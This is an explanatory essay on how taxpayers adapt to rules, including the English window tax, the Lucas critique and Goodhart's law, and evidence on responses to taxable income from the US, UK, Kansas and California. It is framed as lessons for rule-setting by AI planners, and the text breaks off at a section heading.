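# How optimized rules degrade when people adapt: evidence from tax avoidance and its lessons for mechanisms designed by AI

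## What happens to a rule when the people under it adapt?

A tax is a rule that sets how much people owe based on what they own, do or report. People adjust to such rules in ways such as delaying a sale until next year or moving a business to another country. The tax then raises less money than its designer calculated, or causes unintended harm. Economists have studied these responses in tax records for decades. Any rule whose numbers are based on calculations about people faces the same problem, and researchers have begun to use AI systems to do those calculations.

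The English window tax is an unusually plain case. William III introduced it in 1696, supposedly for a short time, to help pay for a war with France and for new coins. Parliament repealed it in 1851. Occupants paid according to the number of windows in their house, a rough sign of their wealth. An inspector could count windows from the street, whereas collectors of the earlier hearth tax had come indoors to count the fireplaces, which people resented.

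*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) describes the jumps in the tax schedule from 1747. Households with nine windows or fewer paid nothing. Those with ten to fourteen paid sixpence on every window, including the first nine. The charge on every window rose to ninepence at fifteen windows and to a shilling (twelve pence) at twenty. The tenth window therefore added five shillings to the bill, while the eleventh added only sixpence. The average income was a little under £20 (400 shillings) a year. Economists call a threshold where the whole bill jumps a notch. At a kink, which is more common, only the rate on additional units jumps.

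Oates and Schwab collected local tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the Shropshire market town of Ludlow. Around the three thresholds the counts look like this:

| Windows | Tax on the windows | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | nothing | 4.2% |
| 9 | nothing | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5s 0d | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7s 0d | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11s 3d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13s 6d | 3.4% |
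| 19 | 14s 3d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20s 0d | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament lowered the window tax threshold and began to charge houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from Wiltshire and Hampshire over the next few years, 27.4 percent had seven windows and 2.9 percent had eight. In the earlier sample, mostly from Ludlow, only 3 percent had seven. The samples come from different parts of the country, so they don't track changes to the same houses, but a spike exactly one window below the new threshold is hard to explain by local taste. In 1766 Parliament extended the tax to seven-window houses. The historian M. Dorothy George, whom Oates and Schwab quote, reported that the number of such houses in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds. Researchers now look for the same kind of clustering, which they call bunching, in income tax returns.

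The tax base, the amount to which a tax rate applies, was the number of windows. The marginal rate, the tax on the next unit, was five shillings at the tenth window and sixpence at the eleventh. A household that permanently bricked up a window practised tax avoidance, which means lowering a bill by legal or arguably legal arrangements. Others boarded up their windows until the collector had gone and then reopened them. This became tax evasion, which is illegal, in 1747, when Parliament set a fine of twenty shillings for each window reopened without notice, twenty to forty times the tax on the window. The line between avoidance and evasion was not always clear. Industrial and retail buildings were exempt, so some householders put a few sacks of grain in a living room and claimed the exemption. The definition of a window was also unclear, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole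 in the wall of his coal cellar.

Gaming differs from both because it concerns the measure rather than the law. It means changing a measured quantity without changing what it stands for. Parliament used windows to tax wealth, but a family that bricked up three of them was as rich as before. The same paper mentions a starker case, in which French officials measured men for conscription. Too few men were recorded just above the minimum height of 1.57 metres and too many just below it, presumably without any change in their actual heights.

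A family that stopped at nine windows paid no window tax but was worse off, because it had given up light and air that it wanted. Economists call this loss excess burden, meaning the loss to people beyond the money the government receives. To estimate it, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households, each choosing its number of windows with and without a simplified version of the 1747 tax. The simulation best matched the real records when households responded weakly to price, with a 10 percent rise in the price of windows cutting demand by about 1.5 percent. Even so, nearly 30 percent of the simulated households moved to nine or fourteen windows because of the tax. The excess burden was 13.4 percent of revenue across all households, and 62 percent of the tax paid by households at those two thresholds.

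The low responsiveness makes the second figure worse. Under an ordinary tax on each unit, people who barely respond lose little beyond the tax itself, but at a notch, people who give up windows they badly want lose a great deal.

These numbers are rough. In an earlier working paper also titled *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) found no direct evidence on what a window cost and assumed that sixpence of tax doubled the price. The calculation also counts only what windows were worth to the people who chose them. In city tenements, the landlord owed the tax and blocked the windows, and the tenants lived in the dark. A physician traced a typhus epidemic that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to one such house. A reviewer advised Oates and Schwab to treat the physician's opinion skeptically, but medical officers petitioned Parliament against the tax on the same grounds in 1846.

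### Choosing the numbers

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what people pay or receive based on what they do or report. A tax schedule is one example. Mechanism design means choosing such rules so that people pursuing their own interests bring about the result the designer wants. The planner is the party that sets the rule, whether a parliament or a computer program. An optimized rule is one whose numbers the planner chose to maximize a stated objective under an assumed model of behaviour.

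Nothing suggests that Parliament optimized the window tax in this sense, but a simple example shows what that would involve. In a town of 100 houses with twelve windows each, a planner's objective might be to raise as much as possible by charging *r* pence per window on any house with ten or more. The planner also needs a model of how households will respond, and assumes that for every penny on the rate, five households will brick up three windows and pay nothing. Revenue is then 12*r* × (100 − 5*r*) pence. A search over values of *r* finds that revenue peaks at ten pence, where fifty households brick up windows and the other fifty pay ten shillings each, for a total of £25.

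All the effort of optimizing goes into the search, and all the risk sits in the number five.

### Two warnings from the 1970s

By the 1970s economists were evaluating policy for whole countries in much this way. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), reduced the method to one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, x is policy, and ε is a random shock. The function F describes how people consume, invest and set prices. Analysts estimate θ, the fixed parameters of F, from past data, then use these estimates to simulate several policies and compare the results by some measure of social benefit.

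Lucas argued that θ does not stay fixed. The numbers in θ summarize choices that people made while they expected a certain kind of policy. A different policy changes which choices are best, and so, he concluded, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In his notation θ becomes θ(λ), where λ describes the policy itself. So a model can predict next quarter very well for years, as long as policy keeps its usual pattern, and still be useless for choosing a new policy.

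One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits on investment, treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions turns it on and off, and firms know this. A permanent credit makes equipment somewhat cheaper to own in every future year. A credit that will be gone next year works more like a sale, and a firm that buys now gets the whole saving. Lucas took a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and depreciation of 15 percent, and imagined a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching it on would raise the capital that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method predicts. He assumed that firms adjust completely within a year.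 He thought a more realistic delay would lower the ratio somewhat, but still expected the true effect to be several times the estimate.

Lucas thought economists could make good estimates of the effects of tax rules that are stable and that people understand, because then the analyst and the taxpayer expect the same thing. He ruled out forecasting the response to arbitrary, unannounced changes. People sometimes misread his critique as a claim that nobody can predict the effects of policy.

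Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money, and each chose the measure of it that had shown the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

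Goodhart calls his remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. If a bank picks the series with the best past fit, part of that fit is likely to be luck, and the fit would then worsen somewhat even if nobody changed their behaviour. He acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 also make the evidence harder to interpret.

Lucas's critique and Goodhart's law overlap, and writers often conflate them. Lucas argued deductively that if people choose what is best for them given the policy, the estimated relationships must change when the policy changes. His argument applies whether or not the policy sets a target. Goodhart described a pattern without giving a single cause for it. He meant it to cover officials too, since an authority that has announced a target may ignore others' manipulation of the figure. Writers have since applied the law so broadly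 that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest its meaning may have become ambiguous.

The number of windows became a poorer guide to wealth once people could save money by having fewer, as Goodhart's law predicts. The Lucas critique would apply to a clerk in 1760 who forecast revenue by multiplying the number of houses with nine windows by next year's rates, without allowing for households that would cut down to seven. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a similar problem, in which a model learns from honest data but the people it later assesses can alter their data at a known cost. Performative prediction is the general study of models that change the population they describe.

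### How the loss comes about

In the imaginary town with the tenpenny rate, people might respond as the planner supposed but in greater numbers, with eight households bricking up windows for each extra penny instead of five. Eighty households would then escape the tax, and the town would collect £10 instead of the expected £25. The best available rate, sixpence, would have raised £15 12s. The planner would therefore lose £15 against the forecast but only £5 12s against the best rate, and could recover the £5 12s by measuring the response again and changing only the rate.

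People may also respond in a way that the model leaves out. Their action set is everything they can do in response to a rule, and this planner's model includes only two actions, bricking up windows and paying the tax. Suppose households start using sacks of grain to pass rooms off as granaries. Receipts fall, and a planner who refits the old model to the new receipts will conclude that people are very sensitive to the rate and will cut it, when the town needs a definition of a granary. Parliament's remedy in 1747 included heavy fines and better administration as well as new rates. In *New Book* (2022), a post announcing his *A Hacker's Mind*, the security writer Bruce Schneier uses "hack" for something that a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and tax loopholes are his leading example. Such a response can be legal and still make the planner's calculation wrong.

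The response to a tax can also grow over time. Thousands of windows disappeared the day after William Pitt tripled the window tax in 1797, but other changes took decades because they required new buildings, such as the apartment house in Edinburgh with a whole floor of windowless bedrooms. Oates and Schwab suggest that this slowness may partly explain why their estimated response is so low. A planner who checks the receipts after a year will see the effect of bricked-up windows but miss the effect of new buildings designed to avoid the tax. Forecasters hoped that their models' parameters, θ, would drift slowly enough for the models to stay roughly right for a few quarters. Lucas answered that some policy changes shift θ at once, and that the slow shifts must be taken into account too.

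All of this can happen in one town in the same year, and a fall in receipts looks much the same whatever the cause.

Whether adaptation is a loss depends on the rule's objective. Parliament taxed windows to raise money and did not want fewer of them. A pollution tax is meant to make polluters bear the cost of the harm they do, so a factory that cuts its emissions to save tax is doing what the planner hoped, and a shrinking tax base is good news. Similarly, the government offers an investment tax credit because it wants firms to bring their purchases forward. Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen argued in 1985 that even notches deserve serious consideration when a government is trying to encourage or discourage some activity. People can still game such taxes. A factory can lower its reported emissions by fitting a filter or by tampering with the meter, and the planner has to find out which one it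 did.

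## What have taxpayers done when tax rates changed?

An income tax gives people far more ways to respond than a window tax did. Someone who faces a higher rate next year can work less, take a bonus in December instead of April, hold a business in a different legal form, or move to another state. All of these lower the income on the tax return, and a planner can rarely tell from the return alone which of them happened. In the past forty years, a few governments have changed their rates sharply enough, and kept good enough records, for economists to separate the responses at least in part.

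In a 2002 article in the NBER Reporter, the newsletter of the National Bureau of Economic Research, economist Joel Slemrod saw "a clear hierarchy of behavioral responses" to the US tax reforms of the 1980s. People changed the timing of taxable events most readily. "Renaming", his term for changing the accounting or legal form of income without changing the activity behind it, ranked second. How much people worked, saved and invested changed much less. Economists use the term income shifting for moving income to another year, person, legal form or country where it is taxed less.

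Cost explains most of this ordering. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, a tribute to Slemrod by a former student, gives the reasoning. A person has many ways to remove a dollar from taxable income, and each is worth using for as long as removing the next dollar costs less than the tax on it. People therefore push every method to the point where

t = Δg / ΔI

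A taxpayer gains from a little more avoidance when its cost, Δg, is less than the tax it saves, tΔI, where t is the marginal rate and ΔI is the taxable income removed. At a rate of 40 percent, spending 45 cents to remove a dollar of taxable income loses money, while a method that costs 5 cents a dollar attracts almost everyone who knows of it. Bringing a payment forward by a few weeks costs a few weeks' interest on the tax. Changing a business's legal form costs mostly one-time legal and accounting fees. Someone who works less and gives up $100 of pay saves $40 of tax but is $60 poorer, and will do it only if the free time is worth at least $60 to them.

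The cost and the reward both depend on how a government writes its tax code, so the ordering can differ between countries. Stantcheva's lecture slides *Effects of Taxes, Part II* (2022) summarize a study of Danish tax reforms by Kleven and Schultz, which found only modest shifting between wages and capital income. Denmark's top rates on the two are close together, so reporting one as the other saves very little tax.

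### The United States in 1986

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top federal rate on personal income from 50 percent to 28 percent over two years. Congress meant it to be revenue-neutral and paid for the lower rates by removing deductions and exemptions. Supply-side advocates of lower rates also expected high earners to work and invest more. Reported incomes at the top jumped right after the reform. In an early study, the economist Martin Feldstein compared the same taxpayers in 1985 and 1988 and found a response so large that the cut would have raised revenue from the rich.

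The top rates, which Stantcheva lists by year, point to another explanation.

| Years | Personal income | Corporate profits | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | 70% | 46% | 28% |
| 1982–86 | 50% | 46% | 20% |
| 1987 | 38.5% | 40% | 28% |
| 1988–90 | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| 1991–92 | 31% | 34% | 28% |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 35% | 28% |

In 1980 a wealthy owner kept 54 cents of a dollar of profit after corporate tax if it stayed inside a corporation, and 30 cents if it was taxed on the owner's personal return. The owner owed a second tax on the corporate profit when taking dividends or selling the shares, but could put that off for years. By 1988 the owner kept 66 cents inside the corporation, before the second tax, and 72 cents on the personal return.

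Owners of closely held companies could act on this without changing their business by electing to become an S corporation, which pays no corporate tax and whose profits go directly onto its owners' personal returns. Economists call such firms, together with partnerships and sole proprietorships, pass-through businesses. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009), a review of research on how reported income responds to tax rates, describes a widespread shift to this form immediately after the Act. A later version of the review, a page of which Stantcheva reproduces, adds a second source of the jump. Wealthy people had been buying into partnerships that produced losses to set against their other income. The Act restricted the use of losses from businesses that the taxpayer did not actively run, so these losses disappeared from returns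 and reported income rose although nobody had earned more. The review concludes that the surge in business income on personal returns was not a supply-side success.

For each dollar of profit that moved from corporate to personal returns in 1988, the personal income tax gained 28 cents and the corporate tax lost 34 cents. An analyst who had only the personal returns would have attributed the gain to the lower personal rate. In *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting Between Corporate and Personal Tax Bases?*, Gordon and Slemrod (2000) examined both tax bases and found that a substantial amount of income had moved from corporate to personal returns since 1965, as the gap between the two rates generally narrowed.

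It is hard to say exactly how much of the rise was real, because top incomes were already growing quickly in the 1980s for reasons that may have had little to do with tax. Slemrod judged that no important real variable responded markedly. The pattern across incomes supports him. Stantcheva notes a clear link between tax rates and reported income for the top 1 percent, and almost none for the next 9 percent. If lower rates made people in general work harder, prosperous dentists and engineers, who had fewer opportunities to change the form of their income, should have responded somewhat too.

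The same Act also led investors to sell assets earlier. It raised the top tax rate on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20 to 28 percent starting in 1987. Because the tax is due only when an asset is sold, investors could choose which year to pay it. They reported 96.3 percent more gains in 1986 than in 1985, according to Slemrod's *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*, and gains were depressed in 1987.

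A simple calculation suggests that the sales investors moved up to 1986 were ones they had planned to make within about six years. On $100 of gain, an investor could pay $20 in tax at once or $28 later. At 6 percent interest, $20 grows to $28 in a little under six years, so an investor who planned to hold the shares for twenty years did better to wait. The response was huge, but it ended once this limited stock of sales had been made.

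### Stock options before the 1993 rise

Bill Clinton won the presidency in November 1992 after promising to raise tax rates on high incomes, and the top rate rose from 31 percent in 1992 to 39.6 percent in 1993. After the election, high earners had several weeks when they knew roughly what was coming and could still report income at the old rate. Most salaried people could do little in that time, but corporate executives with stock options could exercise them before the year ended.

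A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a number of the company's shares at the price on the day of the grant, usually after waiting three to five years. The executive chooses when to use ("exercise") it, and the difference between the grant price and the current price counts as wages that year. For example, exercising an option on 100,000 shares at $20 when the shares trade at $50 yields $3 million of wage income. The federal income tax on that was $930,000 in December 1992 and $1,188,000 in January 1993. An executive who exercised a few weeks sooner saved $258,000 and could still keep the shares and any later rise in their price. However, the executive had to find the cash to buy the shares, pay the tax earlier, and give up the chance to watch the price longer before committing any money.

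The economist Austan Goolsbee studied executives' pay around the time of this change. According to Stantcheva's summary of his results, executives responded strongly in the short run, by exercising options early, but very little in the long run. Any reduction in their work because of the tax can be no larger than that small long-run response.

The two responses are easy to confuse in tax records. Suppose a group of people earns $100 million every year and moves $20 million of it from 1993 into 1992. Their returns show $120 million for 1992, $80 million for 1993 and $100 million for 1994. A planner who compares 1992 with 1993 sees income fall by a third. Tax receipts in 1993 are $31.7 million, barely more than the $31 million a year collected at the old rate, so the increase seems to raise almost no extra revenue. From 1994, the new rate brings in $39.6 million a year. The government permanently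 loses only the $1.7 million in tax that the group saved by moving income.

National data show a similar pattern. Figures in Stantcheva's slides, which exclude capital gains, imply that the top 1 percent's share of income fell between 1992 and 1993. If we skip both distorted years and compare 1991 with 1994, the share rose despite the higher rate. The tax presumably didn't cause the rise. Top incomes were growing anyway, and that growth could hide a modest real response to the tax.

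Asset sales surged in 2012, before the top rate on capital gains rose from 15 to 23.8 percent in 2013. Executives also changed when they exercised their stock options, though by less than in 1992.

"Long run" in this research means a few years. Some adjustments, such as choosing a career or building up savings, are as slow as new construction was under the window tax. Saez and colleagues point out that a new distribution of wealth might take decades or even generations to settle, and that studies of one to five years cannot detect such effects. Retiming inflates the first-year response relative to the lasting one, while slow adjustment reduces it.

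### Britain's 50 percent rate

In the spring of 2009 the British government announced that from April 2010 it would tax income above £150,000 at 50 percent instead of 40. It described the rate as temporary. *The additional rate of income tax*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, sets out the Treasury's March 2010 calculation. About 300,000 people would together owe an extra £7.5 billion if they changed nothing. The Treasury assumed it would lose £4.9 billion of this because people would work less, retire, leave the country or find ways to avoid the tax. It expected to collect the remaining £2.6 billion in 2012–13.

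The calculation contained nothing about timing, although people had almost a year's notice. Owners of companies paid themselves dividends early, and employers brought bonuses forward. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, later estimated that high earners had moved between £16 billion and £18 billion of income into 2009–10, the last year of the 40 percent rate. The OBR put the effect on tax due at:

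| Tax year | Effect of the early income on tax due |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | +£6.1 billion |
| 2010–11 | −£5.0 billion |
| 2011–12 | −£1.4 billion |
| 2012–13 | −£0.6 billion |

The four figures add up to a loss of about £1 billion, which is small for such a large movement of income. The movement did more damage to the government's knowledge of the new rate's effects, because HMRC had to judge the rate from its first year, and taxpayers had already moved much of their income out of that year.

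HMRC published its evaluation with the March 2012 Budget. BBC News' *Budget 2012* (2012) reported that the incomes of people above £150,000 had dropped from £116 billion in 2009–10 to £87 billion in 2010–11. HMRC estimated what they would have been without the new rate by looking at how this group's incomes had moved in the past alongside the stock market and the incomes of people earning £115,000 to £150,000, who did not pay the new rate. This gave £107 billion for 2010–11, a shortfall of £20 billion. HMRC attributed £12.3 billion of the shortfall to income that people had already taken the year before and £7.7 billion to a lasting response. The response was stronger than the Treasury had assumed. HMRC concluded, in a passage quoted in a critique by the Tax Justice Network (2013), that the rate was "yielding around £1 billion or less" and might even be losing money. The OBR cut its own estimate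 of the yield for 2012–13 from £2.7 billion to £0.6 billion, and the government lowered the rate to 45 percent from April 2013.

HMRC based its estimates on the returns of people who had filed promptly. *50p tax*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, finds that HMRC's figure of £87 billion for the affected group was close to the £86.5 billion in later data. HMRC's figures for the comparison group, people with incomes just below the threshold, were less accurate. Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, repeated the exercise with fuller data and found that this group's incomes had fallen by 4 percent in 2010–11, where HMRC's early figures showed a rise of 6 percent. The early figures showed a rise because more of these people had filed on time than in the year before, partly due to pressure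 from HMRC. Since incomes just below the threshold had also fallen, the 50 percent rate had caused less of the drop above it, and the estimated shortfall shrank from about £20 billion to £16.2 billion.

That would make the rate look better, but the other part of HMRC's method also had a weakness. To estimate which years the early income came from, HMRC took people whose incomes had previously been stable and assumed that any extra income in 2009–10, up to one normal year's worth, came out of 2010–11. It didn't check this against what they later reported. Someone who had taken all of the next year's dividends early would report none that year, but many people still reported some. Browne and Phillips used the later returns and concluded that only about 45 percent of the early income came from 2010–11, compared with the 70 percent or so that HMRC had assumed. Timing therefore explained less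 of the fall in income, and more of the fall was lasting. On these figures, the 50 percent rate lowered revenue.

Browne and Phillips put little weight on that result. Small changes to the equation for the missing incomes changed the result substantially, and the margin of error included HMRC's original estimate. People who believed the rate was temporary may also have delayed income until it fell, which would look the same in the data as a lasting response. According to Public Finance's 2017 report of the findings, a 50 percent rate could raise up to £2 billion more or lose more than twice that amount. The OBR's 2014 review, *Effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts*, found no strong evidence for changing the 2012 judgement.

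The evaluation cannot show how much of the response was a real change in work, because a surgeon who stops operating on Fridays and a surgeon who pays more into a pension both report less income. The difference matters to the Treasury because it will eventually tax the pension.

High earners had a year's notice of the cut to 45 percent, and they delayed income from 2012–13 until the lower rate arrived. Forecasters had learned to expect this and allowed for £6.25 billion of delayed income. The OBR later estimated that people had deferred about £1.7 billion of tax. Shifting income between years had raised incomes in the year before the 50 percent rate and lowered them in its first and third years. The rate lasted only three years, and Browne and Phillips could not find one in which incomes had reached their long-run level.

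### Kansas

Kansas offers the best view of relabelling because its reform gave people a strong reason to report wages as business income. In 2012 Governor Sam Brownback signed a law that lowered the state's income tax rates and, from January 2013, removed the tax on pass-through business income. Wages were still taxed at up to 4.9 percent. Brownback presented the law as an experiment in whether tax cuts create growth. The economists Arthur Laffer and Stephen Moore, who had advised the state, said that cutting taxes "can have a near immediate and permanent impact" (quoted in Show-Me Institute 2019).

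The law gave people a reason to start businesses and to describe their existing work as a business. *The Impact of State Taxes on Pass-Through Businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a custodian who becomes an independent contractor to her own employer. The employer can pay her a little less while she takes home a little more, and her work stays the same. The best-known beneficiary was Bill Self, the University of Kansas basketball coach, who supplied his services through his own company. He reportedly paid state income tax on $230,000 of the company's $3 million annual profit.

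DeBacker and colleagues used nearly 1.9 million federal tax returns from Kansas and its four neighbours, covering 2010 to 2014. They compared the change in Kansas with the change in the neighbouring states, so that anything affecting the whole region would cancel out. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on Kansas and its neighbours having been on similar paths before the reform, and the researchers checked that they had been.

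After the reform, the share of Kansans reporting self-employment income rose by half a percentage point, from about 18 percent. Few of them were probably new entrepreneurs, because essentially none of the additional businesses had more than $5,000 of expenses, which is very little for a firm with premises, stock or equipment. More Kansans also went from receiving wages from a firm one year to receiving contractor's pay from the same firm the next.

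Among sole proprietors who already had business income, that income rose by $357 in 2013 and $438 in 2014, or 6 to 8 percent. The whole increase came from proprietors who also earned wages, which they could relabel as business income. The same pattern held for owners of partnerships and S corporations. Owners with and without wages surely differ in other ways, but if the tax cut had encouraged people to expand their businesses, those without wages would probably have responded too.

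There was little evidence that real business activity increased. Deductions for equipment, a rough measure of investment, did not rise in the first year and fell slightly in 2014. Sole proprietors did pay their employees a little more in wages, which the researchers consider their best evidence of a real effect. *Pass-Through Entity Responses to Preferential Tax Rates* (DeBacker, Goodman and colleagues, 2018), a companion study, found no effect on the sales or investment of partnerships and S corporations. *The impact of state taxes on pass-through businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the main study, found that some people shifted effort from wage work to work that paid business income. This changed the work they did but did not increase the total amount of work done in Kansas.

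Most of the response in Kansas was relabelling, but relabelling caused only a small part of the lost revenue. The state collected about $496 million less in 2013 than in 2012, and by one estimate only about $8.6 million of this, or 1.7 percent, came from wages that people had turned into business income. The rest followed from the law itself, which lowered everyone's rates and exempted existing businesses. The Tax Foundation's *Kansas may drop pass through exclusion after revenue projections miss mark again* attributes most of the new business activity to "creative accounting", which is probably right. It also reports that the state's original count of beneficiaries had missed 53,000 farmers, who did not have to relabel anything to benefit.

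DeBacker and colleagues caution that the cuts opened a large hole in the state's budget, which may have led Kansans to doubt that the exemption would last. Those who doubted it had little reason to build a business around the exemption, but good reason to relabel their income while it was available. Lucas would have predicted something similar for a tax credit that people expected to end. The legislature did reverse part of the reform in 2017. Kansas is therefore good evidence of how people respond to a tax break they suspect is temporary, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a permanent one.

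### Leaving the state

Kansas had also hoped that the exemption would attract people. Using Census survey data, DeBacker and colleagues found no significant change in the number of people moving in or out. This is unsurprising, since few people would leave their home, school and friends for such a small tax saving. The average sole proprietor in their data had about $5,800 of business income, on which the old tax was roughly $360 a year.

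The same reasoning gives a different answer for the very rich, since the cost of moving does not grow in proportion to wealth. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of the state's billionaires, mainly to pay for health care. Someone with $1 billion would have owed up to $50 million, although the measure excluded real estate and some retirement assets. A person who already has homes in several states may not have to move far to change their official residence, and the tax authority has to work out whether they have really left or have moved mostly on paper.

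The drafters set an early residency date to keep people from avoiding the tax by moving away. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire tax explained*, the tax would have applied to people who were resident in California at the beginning of 2026, ten months before the vote, so anyone who left after seeing the polls would still have owed it. Britain, by contrast, gave taxpayers a year's warning in 2009 and did not penalize them for acting on it. But the sponsors had filed the California initiative in 2025, so people who were paying attention could still leave before January, and the Center expected opponents to challenge the date in court. The date also could not stop billionaires who resented the tax, or feared another, from paying it and then leaving, and California would lose their income tax every year afterwards.

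The rival revenue estimates differ mainly over this last point. The measure's backers aimed to raise about $100 billion over five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of California voters don't back proposed wealth tax, poll shows*. At 5 percent, that requires some $2 trillion of wealth to remain taxable. *CA Decides*, a ballot guide from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, agreed that the tax would probably bring in money at first. But it estimated an eventual net loss of $25 billion, after counting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. The backers' figure covers only receipts from the wealth tax, while Hoover's covers the state's whole budget over many years. Hoover's is more relevant, but it rests on a guess about how many billionaires would leave for good. The Kansas data can't settle that, because they come from people with a few hundred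 dollars at stake. The federal government would also count the losses differently from California, because a billionaire who moves to Texas still pays federal income tax.

Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure, saying it could drive wealthy residents away. Its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Voters rejected the measure, with 53.8 percent against it when 83 percent of the ballots had been counted, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). Because the tax won't take effect, nobody will find out which estimate was closer. The health care workers' union that sponsored it plans to try again in 2028. If the union picks a future residence date, billionaires who want to leave before then will have much longer to arrange it.

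## How is the response measured, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The planner in the imaginary window-tax town had to supply one number, the households lost for each extra penny. For an income tax, the usual counterpart is the elasticity of taxable income: the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of the next dollar that a taxpayer keeps rises by one percent. In the notation of Saez and colleagues,

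e = ((1 − τ) / z) × (∂z / ∂(1 − τ))

Here z is reported income, τ is the marginal rate and 1 − τ is the share kept. Suppose the rate falls from 40 to 34 percent. The taxpayer now keeps 66 cents of the next dollar instead of 60, which is 10 percent more. If reported income rises 4 percent, from $200,000 to $208,000, the elasticity is 0.4.

The elasticity covers every kind of response at once, from working longer to hiding less. That suits a planner who only wants to predict the tax base, but it can mislead one who wants to predict total revenue, because a dollar that moves to the corporate tax or to next year counts as a full response even though the government will tax it there. Studies of working hours alone usually find an elasticity close to zero for men of prime working age, so an estimate of 0.4 probably reflects a good deal besides changes in work. Saez and colleagues report that the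 economists Moffitt and Wilhelm checked this directly, using a survey that asked people about both their hours and their income. High earners' incomes surged between 1983 and 1989, but their reported hours did not rise.

### Comparing people whose rates changed differently

Nobody can observe what taxpayers would have reported if their rate had stayed the same. Economists therefore compare a group whose rate changed a lot, H, with a group whose rate changed less, M:

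e = (Δlog z_H − Δlog z_M) / (Δlog(1 − τ_H) − Δlog(1 − τ_M))

Each Δlog is roughly a percentage change. The numerator is how much faster H's income grew than M's, and the denominator is how much more H's share kept rose than M's. DeBacker and colleagues used this difference-in-differences method for Kansas, but they could compare it with four neighbouring states. When a national government raises its top rate, the only people left to compare with have lower incomes, and the incomes of the rich move differently from other people's for many reasons besides tax.

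Many people with very high incomes are having an unusually good year, and their incomes tend to fall the next year whether or not taxes change. In the 1980s, between 28 and 40 percent of the households in the top 1 percent each year had not been there the year before. The Americans in the top 1 percent in 1992 reported $460,000 on average, and the same people reported $400,000 in 1993, when the top rate went up. But the people in the top 1 percent in 1993 reported $430,000. Half of the apparent fall comes from tracking the same people after an unusually good year. This effect, called reversion to the mean, exaggerates the response to a tax increase on the rich and hides part of the response to a tax cut.

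Rising inequality, which also complicated the 1986 and 1993 comparisons, has the opposite effect. It makes the rich seem more responsive to a tax cut and less responsive to an increase. When American tax rates fell in the 1980s, the two errors worked in opposite directions, and economists had no reliable way to tell which was larger.

The comparison can go wrong even if neither problem arises. Suppose the share kept rises by 40 percent for the top group, which has an elasticity of 0.5, and by 20 percent for the comparison group, which doesn't respond at all. Top incomes rise by 20 percent. The formula divides 20 by the difference between 40 and 20 and gives an elasticity of 1, twice the top group's true elasticity. Something like this may have happened with the 1986 reform, which also cut rates for people just below the top.

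That reform changed the definition of taxable income too. It raised the taxable share of a long-term capital gain from 40 to 100 percent, so reported incomes would have risen even if everyone had behaved as before. Researchers try to apply one definition to both years, but either definition distorts the result. Congress also ended the deduction for interest on consumer loans, and many people switched to home equity loans, whose interest they could still deduct. An analyst who uses the new definition for both years will count the extra home loan interest as a fall in income and miss the matching fall in consumer loan interest.

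Saez and colleagues show how much all this matters by estimating the response to the 1993 increase in several ways, from tax returns for 1991 to 1997:

| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Whoever was in the top 1% against whoever was in the next 9%, 1992 and 1993 | 1.00 |
| The same groups, 1991–97 | −0.40 |
| The same groups, 1991–97, allowing each its own trend | 1.33 |
| The same people followed from 1992 to 1993, top 1% against next 9% | 1.40 |
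| The same people followed, top 1% against next 49% | 1.88 |
| The same people followed year by year, 1991–97, allowing for their starting income | 0.5 to 0.6 |

A negative elasticity would mean that people report more income when the government takes more of it. The table's large positive figures mostly reflect income that executives and others moved from 1993 into 1992, and reversion to the mean raised them further. The last row uses the most careful method, but that method assumes that reversion to the mean and the growth of inequality were steady throughout, and the same specification gave much smaller figures when the researchers changed how they predicted each person's tax rate.

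### From Feldstein to 1,720 estimates

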